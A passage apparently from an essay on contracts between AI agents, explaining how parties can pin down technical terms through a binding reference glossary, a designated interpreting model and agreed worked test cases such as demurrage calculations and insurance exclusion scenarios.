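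A common reference source, such as a named edition of a shipping glossary, covers many terms at once and prevents the agents from retrieving different documents. The agents should quote it exactly rather than paraphrase it. In Wu and Xiao's test, the original glossary entries raised DeepSeek's accuracy on questions about the jargon of online communities from 66% to 93%, while a model's paraphrases raised it only to 79%. These questions are less reliable than the others in the test because many had more than one defensible answer, and their writers had seen the entries. The contract should make the source binding, because two agents as different as those in the test by Ejaz and colleagues might otherwise dispute whether its definitions are correct.

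The parties could go further and name one model to interpret disputed terms. That would give them a single answer, but it might depend on the wording of the question, as it did with the older models in Purushothama and colleagues' study. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tests interpreters by hiding language in a contract and asking them to recover it from the rest. As the paper acknowledges, this test reveals little about matters the parties disagreed on or did not want a court to settle.

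**Agreed test cases** check how the agents use a term. The parties, not the agents, have to set the answers. For demurrage, they might write that if a ship is kept 36 hours beyond the agreed loading time at 20,000 dollars a day, the exporter owes 30,000 dollars. An agent that treats demurrage as a charge on containers would answer zero. One that counts part of a day as a full day would answer 40,000 dollars, an error that a loosely worded definition might not prevent.

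A larger set could look like Mridul and colleagues' 58 insurance situations. In one, the insured person dies by suicide 13 months after the policy begins, which separates contracts that exclude suicide for 12 months from those that exclude it for 24. The researchers also encoded the contracts as a database with fixed categories, so that the same query always gives the same result. This took a good deal of manual work. They also used the database's answers to mark the models, so the study doesn't independently test the database's accuracy.

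For a few important terms, the parties can write a definition and a handful of worked cases with little effort. The definition applies to situations that nobody listed, and the parties can use the cases to check whether the agents apply it as intended. For a contract with hundreds of technical terms, the parties would more realistically rely on a named reference source and write cases only for the terms that affect the most money.
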